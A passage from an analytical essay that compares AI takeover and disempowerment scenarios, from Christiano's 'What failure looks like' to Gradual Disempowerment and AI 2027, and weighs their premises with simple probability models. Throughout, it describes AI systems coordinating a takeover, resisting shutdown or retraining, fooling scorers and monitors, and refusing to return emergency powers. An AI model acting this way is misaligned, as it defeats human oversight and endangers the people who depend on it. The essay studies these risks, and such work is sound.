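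At that point the copies do best by taking over, whether they care about reward or about something else they picked up in training. The break is a correlated defection that becomes permanent when people can no longer retrain the copies or shut them down. Delegation happens mostly inside one company and much faster than in Christiano's essay. It is also easier to explain why the copies would defect at the same time, because copies of one model would tend to share aims and reach the same conclusions. Cotra assumes that Magma is racing its competitors and takes only fairly obvious precautions, and she thinks penalizing early warning signs would probably teach Alex to be patient.

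In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) gave his fullest explanation of why many different systems might turn against people at the same time. In his scenario, AI systems by then write most code, run infrastructure, would fight any war and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. If all of them wanted to disempower people, they would probably succeed. He thought this would be true even in an optimistic future, but that the systems there would not want to.

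While takeover is impossible, a system that misbehaves will lose, because other systems will oppose it or report it. Once the systems can succeed by acting together, they face the coordination problem described earlier, in which it is stable for all of them to stay loyal and also stable for all of them to join a takeover. Christiano compared this to a coup and suggested several ways the systems could move from loyalty to takeover. A war might make it harder for people to notice and respond to problems. A few systems might start behaving strangely, which would make human control look weaker and lead more systems to join. Systems might also tell one another that it was time to act.

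The cascade in the 2023 talk has a different cause from the one in his 2019 essay. In the essay, automated systems fail because the disturbance pushes them outside their training conditions. In the talk, systems join in because a takeover looks increasingly likely to succeed, and each grabs its "own reward channel". The same war could trigger either cascade, but a more robust system would resist the first, whereas its robustness could make it more effective at taking part in the second.

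An audience member asked whether AI systems might take over one country first. Christiano said that depended on their aims. Systems that only wanted to control a computer for thirty seconds would cause small, strange failures, which would be useful evidence. The danger was that people would train the next systems not to do those particular things. This could teach a system to behave well, or teach it that "if we're going to do something bad, it's got to be bigger". He did not know which it would learn. He considered the whole account speculative, put its probability in the tens of percent, and expected that laboratories would probably see clear signs first if the problem was real.

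### Damage that builds until a shock

In a paper that first appeared in 2024, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh described an existential risk from AI that does not involve a takeover. She distinguished "decisive" existential risk, in which an advanced AI system causes one overwhelming event, from "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms weaken a society until some event brings it down.

Her illustration combines manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance, economic instability and violations of rights. None of these is an existential threat alone. But, for example, people who no longer trust the news may ignore an emergency warning, and a government in an economic crisis may postpone repairs to its networks. An attack on critical infrastructure that a healthier society could have withstood can then cause a general collapse.

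Kasirzadeh's ending is as sudden as Christiano's, but it comes mostly from correlated breakdown. Widespread use can do the damage even if the systems have no hidden aims and people have given them little authority. This version therefore avoids the difficult question of how separate systems would agree to turn against people. The collapse is irreversible because society has already used up its ability to cope, as in the earlier example of a country whose repairs take longer than its reserves last. As with any breakdown, though, the damage has to be severe enough to prevent rebuilding.

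### Decline without a crash

Kulveit and colleagues developed the opposite possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to serve them. Changes in one institution also put pressure on the others, since companies that profit from automation can use their money to influence law and public opinion.

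Without any AI system rebelling, people lose control because nothing depends on them any more, and they cannot regain it because they have nothing left to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could be permanent and could even end in human extinction.

Kulveit and colleagues had cited Christiano's essay as arguing that sudden disempowerment was unlikely. One commenter objected that the essay includes a sudden disempowerment, and that it argues mostly against a sudden jump in AI capabilities that takes everyone by surprise. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, accepted the correction and promised to fix the summary. The mistake is easy to make if "gradual" can refer either to the growth of AI or to the loss of control. The online essay *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* likewise cites Christiano for the "whimper" at the end of Part I, and presents the work of Kulveit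 and colleagues as further support for it.

A more serious dispute was over whether the decline could happen if AI systems did what their owners wanted. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, doubted it. He expected shareholders and officials to ask their AI advisers whether they were about to lose power, and to act on the answer. He was more worried about some people using AI to take power from others.

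A defender of the paper replied with a thought experiment. Group A asks its AI to make the group as powerful as possible, and group B asks for the same thing on the condition that its people stay in charge. At the end of each week, only the more powerful group survives. The defender predicted that group A would win and that its people would no longer control it. Greenblatt thought the condition might set group B back once, after which it would keep up.

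If staying in charge reduces group B's power by a tenth once and both groups then grow at the same rate, group B will always have 90% as much power as group A. If it instead reduces group B's power by 1% every week, group B will have about 35% as much after two years and 7% after five. The argument for a gradual end requires an ongoing loss like the weekly one, and nobody knows whether human control would cause one.

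Duvenaud was unsure whether collective action problems become easier when everyone gets smarter. He compared people who have AI advisers to monkeys who have human advocates and live in a valuable forest beside a city. The advocates are loyal, but governments and companies keep bidding for the land, and even the monkeys with investments end up selling and later run out of money for rent. However, Greenblatt noted that feeding everyone costs around 1% of the world's output, so an economy that had grown enormously could afford to keep people alive. Another participant replied that keeping people alive was a low bar, because living as comfortably as today would cost far more.

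*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment are less distinctive than they first appear, because they rely on misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people. The exception is a case with moderately misaligned systems that do not seek power, which the essay likens to Christiano's "whimper" scenario and treats as perhaps plausible.

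One of the paper's authors said in the same discussion that he was interested in gradual disempowerment partly because it would make a sudden takeover more likely, somewhat as a race between developers does. A commenter under *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* compared the process to a bank failure, which happens slowly and then all at once. An organization may have lost the ability to do something long before it tries and fails. The commenter added that European colonization took centuries, but that particular societies often lost power quickly.

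*AI 2027*, another scenario from 2025, kept a violent ending. Kokotajlo and his co-authors described a race between the United States and China in which each country gives its leading AI system more and more authority over research, industry and the armed forces. In one of its two endings, the two countries' misaligned systems agree on a successor that serves both their aims while appearing to enforce a peace treaty. A few years later, when robots can run the economy, the successor kills most people with biological weapons. Because very few systems defect, they can coordinate easily.

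### After the summer of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a real case to compare with the scenarios. It most resembles the reward-seeking versions in Christiano's interview and talk, because the agents cooperated to fool a scorer, much as the factory and its auditors do in his 2021 story. It is less like Part II, in which the systems behave well for a long time first.

In 2023 Christiano had expected early systems to try half-measures of this kind, but he doubted that such events would stop development. He said people would not give up on language models even if one threatened to kill a user's family. His concern about training applies to the July records. Developers who use those records to discourage similar attacks could produce agents that don't want to break into other companies' systems, or agents that do so only when nobody can punish them.

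### How the scenarios compare

| Scenario | What people delegate | Sudden break? | Main mechanism | Why people can't reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part I (2019) | Business, policing, government | No | Drift towards proxies | Too complex to repair |
| Part II (2019) | Most institutions | Yes, in a crisis | Breakdown and defection | Dependence, and systems that resist removal |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story (2021) | Industry, defence, monitoring | Yes, but unseen | Defection to control the sensors | No trustworthy sensors left |
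| Production Web (2021) | Companies and their suppliers | No | Slow loss of command | Factories defend themselves and supply basic needs |
| Drift off the rails (2021) | Nearly all mental work | Only if people resist or systems defect | Slow loss of command | AI systems outnumber people |
| Copies of Alex (2022) | Research | Yes | Defection | People cannot retrain or stop the copies |
| Two stable situations (2023) | Infrastructure, war, monitoring | Yes | Defection | Monitors join the takeover |
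| Accumulative risk (2024) | Many everyday functions | Yes, after a shock | Breakdown | Society has lost its resilience |
| Gradual disempowerment (2025) | Economy, state, culture | Not required | Slow loss of command | People have no leverage left |
| *AI 2027*, race ending (2025) | Research, industry, armed forces | Yes | Defection by a few systems | Most people are dead |

The scenarios without a crash depend on competition and a gradual loss of control. In most of the scenarios with a crash, AI systems turn against people. Christiano's essay is unusual in attributing the same crash to both malfunctioning and disloyal systems. Later writers have mostly treated these causes separately. Kasirzadeh kept the malfunctions but not the disloyalty. Christiano's 2023 talk kept the cascade, but each step in it is an AI system's decision to join.

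## Whether the sudden ending follows from the gradual story

Christiano did not write out his sudden ending as a formal argument, but it seems to need seven premises:

1. Critical functions come to depend on automated systems.
2. The systems' aims diverge from what people want, in ways that stay hidden in normal conditions.
3. The divergences are correlated, so many systems would go wrong in the same circumstances.
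4. A large shock comes.
5. Failure spreads, or defection pays, faster than people respond.
6. People cannot recover what they have lost.
7. The systems that remain keep people out.

If all seven conditions are true at the same time, people lose control suddenly and permanently. The gradual story in Part I of *What failure looks like* includes only some of them.

| Premise | Does the gradual story supply it? | What else it needs |
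|---|---|---|
| 1. Dependence | Yes | Nothing |
| 2. Hidden divergence | Partly | For concealed aims, training that produces them |
| 3. Correlation | No | Shared models, suppliers, measures or aims |
| 4. A large shock | No | A war, disaster or cyberattack at the wrong time |
| 5. Speed | Partly | For defection, systems that expect to gain from it |
| 6. No recovery | Partly | A failure to keep up skills and reserves |
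| 7. Exclusion | No | Systems that resist removal |

The gradual story describes growing dependence on automation. The cost-cutting that drives this dependence also removes staff, stocks and spare equipment, so failures spread faster and recovery gets harder. But a country could automate just as much and still pay for drills and reserves, so delegation makes it likely, though not certain, that people will lose the ability to recover.

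Flawed proxies can explain hidden malfunctions. But whether a system conceals an aim of its own depends on what training produces, and people could delegate the same work to systems that have no such aim.

Delegation doesn't require systems to be similar either, since a thousand firms could each design their own. In practice, firms share suppliers, different models make some of the same mistakes and, as Dung and Mai argue, common alignment techniques share weaknesses. This is a good reason to expect systems to malfunction together, but a much weaker reason to expect them to defect together.

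Wars and earthquakes happen whether or not ports are automated, but delegation affects how large a shock must be to do lasting harm. Exclusion is the hardest premise to derive from the gradual story, because a dispatch program that misreads flood data does not stop an engineer from replacing it.

### Evidence about different systems

Some of these premises can be true of either a breakdown or a defection, which can make the argument look better supported than it is. Shared exam mistakes are evidence that models would malfunction together, and the attack on Hugging Face is evidence that copies of one model can organize. Using the exam results to support correlation and the attack to support exclusion shows only that some systems may fail together and that others may resist people, but the argument requires both to happen in the same crisis.

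The sudden ending could happen without a general revolt. Suppose a faulty update disables the software at forty of a country's fifty largest freight companies. Two of the ten remaining companies use influence-seeking systems. The government puts all ten in charge of emergency deliveries and gives them powers over ports and fuel. When the emergency ends, the two influence-seeking systems refuse to give those powers back.

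In this version, the malfunctions are correlated, but influence-seeking can be rare and the two systems don't have to arrange a joint defection. This may be the most plausible way to combine Christiano's explanations. But the two systems must hold out against the government and the eight other companies, so anyone defending this version has to show that they could keep people out.

### Entailed, likely or separate?

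The crash does not follow from the gradual story, which can continue without one. Depending on a technology makes its failure worse but doesn't mean it will fail. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) compares dependence on AI to dependence on electricity, which society could not give up without severe disruption. Rich countries have depended on electricity for about a century, through wars and disasters, without losing it everywhere at once.

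Another reading is that the crash is a second story joined to the gradual one. *What failure looks like* supports this, because Christiano makes the crash conditional on influence-seeking patterns appearing and becoming entrenched. Pace's summary also treats the two parts as separate failure modes. They would still interact, since the decline in Part I leaves people more dependent on AI and less able to see what is going wrong.

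Part I could also make a disaster worse without AI systems crashing. In Clarke's example, a program that gives health advice during a pandemic is designed to minimize short-term deaths. It recommends a complete lockdown, which eventually causes more deaths by harming mental health and the economy.

The remaining answer is that the crash is likely given enough time, because a society that stays unable to survive a bad enough crisis will eventually face one. Whether this is right depends on how often such crises occur and how long the society stays that vulnerable.

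### How long the dangerous period lasts

Suppose that each year after society passes the point of no recovery brings a 2% chance of a shock that leads to an unrecoverable crash. The chance of a sudden ending within $T$ years is then

$$1-(1-0.02)^T,$$

which is about 45% over 30 years and about 10% over 5. It reaches even odds after about 34 years.

The 2% is invented, and the formula assumes that the dangerous conditions are definitely present. Shocks occur from time to time, but a hidden weakness shared by many systems either exists or doesn't. If it doesn't, waiting longer won't produce a crash. The table shows three ways to get a 2% chance in the first year.

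| Chance that the systems have the weakness | Yearly chance of a crash if they do | Within 5 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 10% | 45% |
| 50% | 4% | 9% | 35% |
| 10% | 20% | 7% | 10% |

Over a few years the differences are small, but in the last row the chance of a crash never rises above 10%. In that row, ten years without a crash would also reduce the chance that the weakness exists from 10% to about 1%, if nothing else had changed. Past years without a crash would be less reassuring in a society that was still handing over more authority each year.

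Christiano's comments under *What failure looks like* suggest that the period may be short. He wrote that if there is a Dyson sphere (a structure that collects most of a star's energy) in 2050, "it's not clear that anyone really cares what happened during 2048-2049". He expected AI systems to take over by force soon after things went badly wrong, mostly because AI would by then be greatly accelerating technology. The length of the period would depend on how early alignment failed, but he suggested on the order of a year. An outside shock with a 2% chance of happening each year would be unlikely to happen in that time.

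A short period could still be eventful. Clarke cites Christiano's remark that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Suppose natural disasters account for half of the 2%, and upheavals caused by rapid change, such as wars and cyberattacks, for the other half. If thirty years of change happened in one year, natural disasters would still contribute 1%, but upheavals would contribute 26%, for a total of about 27%. Clarke thought faster change would make people more likely to notice a problem but less likely to fix it in time.

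Donald Hobson, commenting on Clarke's essay, thought the period might be longer, with people living for "possibly decades" in a world going wrong in the way Part I describes.

Shulman's view that intermediate states are unstable also implies a short period, but that period can end well if people use fairly well-aligned AI to build better-aligned AI. A reader, SoerenMind, replied that such systems might aim at the wrong thing when asked to do this work. People could guard against that by checking the systems' solutions, but if they could do so, supervising the systems would already have been relatively easy.

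These views can be compared in one model. Suppose the intermediate period can end in a crash, in a slow but complete loss of control, or in people repairing the situation. If these occur at constant yearly rates $c$, $w$ and $r$, the chance that the crash comes first is

$$\frac{c}{c+w+r}.$$

With a crash rate of 0.02 per year, a slow-loss rate of 0.05 and a repair rate of 0.03, the period lasts ten years on average and ends in a crash 20% of the time. If the crash rate stays the same but slow loss and repair each have a rate of 0.5, as Shulman's view might suggest, the period lasts about a year on average and ends in a crash only 2% of the time. If slow loss and repair each have a rate of 0.005, it lasts 33 years on average and ends in a crash two-thirds of the time.

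"Likely given time" is a reasonable conclusion for someone who expects decades of dependence and is fairly confident that the systems share a dangerous weakness. It fits poorly with the short period of dependence that Christiano and Shulman expected. Christiano could still predict a sudden ending, but mostly by assuming that AI capabilities would grow very quickly, and that assumption isn't in Part I.

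### Would imperfect agents cost so much?

The economist Robin Hanson objected to an earlier step in the argument. In economics, an agent is someone paid to act for another person, the principal. When the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does, the agent may be able to get more than the job would otherwise pay, and economists call the extra an agency rent. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson (2019) argued that the principal's losses should grow roughly in proportion to the work. If a business brings in 100 a year and its manager's slack and self-dealing cost the owner 10, a business twice as large should cost her about 20, leaving her about 180 instead of 90.

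Hanson read Christiano as predicting that the losses would outgrow the gains until people were catastrophically worse off. He knew of no support for this in the large literature on agency problems. Economists' models typically assume perfectly rational agents and still find modest losses. He doubted, for example, that a twelve-year-old monarch would do worse by choosing smarter advisers.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson asked Christiano about this for *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). Christiano said his scenario did not need unusually large rents. In his view, ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively richer, much as trade has enriched China, and people would also be better off in absolute terms unless a conflict followed. Carlier and Davidson concluded that the large losses come later and outside the agency relationship. For example, an employee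 who buys a gun with her wages and shoots her employer does enormous harm, but that harm is not an agency rent.

Christiano's answer deals with Hanson's objection, but it means the conflict needs a separate explanation. If people keep getting richer until the conflict starts, then imperfect delegation does not produce the disaster. Ben Garfinkel, another researcher on AI risk, had doubted Part I for a similar reason. Since the Industrial Revolution, people have used more proxies and optimized them harder, while life has improved.

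Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, replied to Hanson that economists' models assume somebody can enforce a contract. Institutions might be unable to enforce one against advanced AI. A real case similar to Hanson's example is Edward V, who became king of England at twelve in 1483. Within three months his uncle Richard, who was supposed to protect him, had taken the throne. The case shows why enforcement matters, because no court could punish the new king. It doesn't show that a gap in ability makes betrayal more likely, since advisers have deposed many adults too.

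Carlier and Davidson gave enforcement less weight because they thought people who could not enforce agreements with AI systems would promptly notice and stop using them. One commenter objected that people might continue if the losses were small compared with the benefits. People who had passed the point of no recovery might not be able to stop.

Christiano worries about the case in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Carlier and Davidson searched the agency literature extensively and consulted specialists, but found only two papers that model this case. They also warned that the models' results vary greatly with their assumptions. Their reply therefore does not settle how large AI agency rents would be.

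Hanson's objection still has some merit, because AI systems are easy to copy, and competition among them might keep their rents low, leaving them little wealth to use against people. But a system that runs a port has influence even if it owns nothing. Hanson also listed easy coordination among agents as one thing that makes them harder to manage, and copies of one model can probably coordinate more easily than rival human managers can.

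### What trial and error can correct

In 2019, Donald Hobson objected that divergence should stay small, because systems that learn by trial and error have to make mistakes where people can see them. He imagined a program that controls a city's traffic lights and learns to keep drivers moving in circles, since a moving car doesn't count as part of a jam. If nobody had told it that crashes were bad, it would cause several that were clearly its fault before it learned to cause only crashes that looked like someone else's fault. By then, the city would probably have shut it down or changed it.

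He expected many such systems, with different proxies, to reveal the common ways they fail. Simulated failures would help too, and the need to collect data and test reliability would slow deployment. People would still be better than the systems at reasoning about new situations and could turn them off. He did not expect the result to be significantly more powerful or less aligned than modern capitalism.

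This is a good argument about ordinary conditions. If a fault shows up once in every thousand years of operation and ten thousand programs are in use, people will see it about ten times a year and can correct it. But if the fault appears only in a national emergency that occurs once in twenty years, people will see it once in twenty years, in all ten thousand programs at the same time. Simulations can fill part of this gap, but only for emergencies that somebody thought to simulate.

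Hobson assumed that conditions in use are statistically similar to those in training, that systems differ from one another, and that people can turn them off. The shock makes conditions unlike those in training, the systems differ much less under the correlation premise, and dependence makes switching them off very harmful. His objection therefore doesn't refute the seven premises, but it shows that competent trial and error could make the gradual decline in Part I much milder than Christiano described.

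Hobson also limited his argument to systems somewhat better than those of 2019. In his comment on Clarke's essay, he was much more pessimistic about superhuman systems. He thought almost any easily measured goal would lead to disaster if a system optimized it hard enough. For example, a law enforcement system might start with education and removing lead pollution, and end by rewiring people's brains to make them perfectly law-abiding.

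### Would AI systems prefer stability?

Another objection is that AI systems that work within law and markets have a lot to lose from a crash. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this could become true but isn't by default. Under present law, an AI system is its developer's property. A company with a system whose goals overlap 40% with its own will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap 80%, which gives a capable system a reason to resist.

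Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, describe this as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose people and AI systems each get a payoff of 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 4, and the opponent gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did. Threatening the AI systems with punishment has little effect if they already expect people to shut them down. A promise never to shut them down would not be credible, because people could break it later.

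Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. People might trade computing power with them for a cancer drug. No court could enforce a promise by either side not to destroy the other, because nobody would be left to sue, but courts could enforce billions of small bargains. If trade raised the value of peace from 3 to 6 in the example, attacking a peaceful partner would no longer be the better choice. Barnett (2024) makes a similar case in *Consider granting AIs freedom* and adds that AI systems with legal freedoms would have less reason to hide their aims. Legal freedoms would then weaken both the premise of hidden divergence and the incentive to defect.

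A crisis could undo this. Even with trade, a side in the example that expects an attack does better by attacking (a payoff of 1 rather than 0), so mutual attack remains stable. A shock that disrupted trade and reduced the value of peace to 3 would restore the original dilemma. Peace would therefore depend on the courts and markets that a large shock is most likely to damage.

The peace also depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people may have a comparative advantage even if AI systems do every job better. If an AI system can earn 1,000 in an hour of research, it might pay a person 100 for a repair that would take the system an hour. But if another copy of the system could do the repair using computing power that costs 5, the system would have no reason to hire the person.

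*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems might respect one another's property without respecting people's, just as people enforce property rights among themselves but gave none to the dodo. Carlier and Davidson thought that systems too powerful for the police and military to restrain would have little to gain from repeated dealings with people, because they could copy themselves, coerce people or cooperate with other AI systems.

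Even a sincere preference for stability would not prevent a correlated breakdown. The funds that sold in August 2007 had good reason to want a calm market. A system that wants stability is less likely to defect and may be more willing to help afterwards, but it may still behave badly in conditions it has never encountered.

### Endings without a break

Clarke explains how people in Part I could lose control for good without a crash. Part I doesn't describe AI systems directly causing extinction. Clarke concludes that it would be an existential catastrophe in itself only if it involved lock-in, meaning that people get stuck in a worse future than they could have had. He describes five mechanisms that might cause lock-in.

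Three factors delay a response. Short-term incentives keep organizations using flawed systems. For example, a police chief might keep a biased prediction program because dropping it would raise the reported crime rate. Influential people who profit from the systems lobby against restrictions. And nobody can be sure that things are going badly, because people who think life is fine can cite clear figures, while their critics have only a vague sense that something is missing.

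The other two can make the delay permanent. Society may become so dependent on AI systems that stopping would bring it close to collapse, especially if it has closed its medical and law schools to save money. The systems may also oppose changes, since switching them off would worsen the results they are optimizing. Clarke imagines a police program that minimizes complaints by the end of each day and gives better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system might cut funding for research into better AI or divide the people who want reform.

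Clarke's closest historical comparison is the colonization of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. They traded land for guns and metal tools. Tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars, so each tribe had a reason to trade even though this weakened the Māori as a whole. Contact with the British was mostly peaceful at first and made the Māori richer. Around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi. Once the British were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars. By 1872 the British had a large share of the power over the country's future.

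This history was violent, but the Māori did not lose control in any single crisis. The British did not need one, because they had gradually gained land and numbers before their interests openly conflicted with those of the Māori. Rohin Shah thought the case fitted the AI scenario surprisingly well. Clarke considered such precedents far from decisive and said he could imagine changing his mind completely.

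The slow ending may also need influence-seeking systems. In a later clarification, quoted by a reader under *What failure looks like*, Christiano wrote that "misaligned power-seeking is the main way the problem is locked in". If the systems follow bad measures but do not resist, people can keep trying to replace them, and a costly repair could succeed even after decades. On this view, the exclusion premise matters for both endings because it explains why the loss is permanent.

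If the systems can keep people out, they may not need a crash. *What failure looks like* mentions "bloodless revolutions", in which influence-seekers work legally or through manipulation. For example, systems that manage most pension funds could vote for company directors who favour automated management and support politicians who agree. They might lawfully win each dispute over who can overrule them, until no one could. The systems would still need to work towards compatible ends, but they would not all have to act in the same week.

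A shock would still help systems that aren't strong enough to defeat working institutions. Christiano wrote that a fate without overt catastrophe is possible "if we last long enough", which suggests he expected a crisis to come first. The slow route takes time, which people may use to repair the situation. The crash requires more things to go wrong at once, but it leaves people less time to respond.

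The slow ending might also be much less bad. Clarke's possibilities range from people dying out as insects do today to people leading fairly worthwhile lives, helped by proxies that turned out to capture much of what they value. He thought Christiano was imagining something in between, with human values as one influence among many, but did not see why that was the most likely result. Pressure to publish makes some academic research worse, but universities still produce much valuable work. Clarke thought that CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime, may have made cities less safe than they would otherwise have been, because officers underreported crimes to improve their figures.
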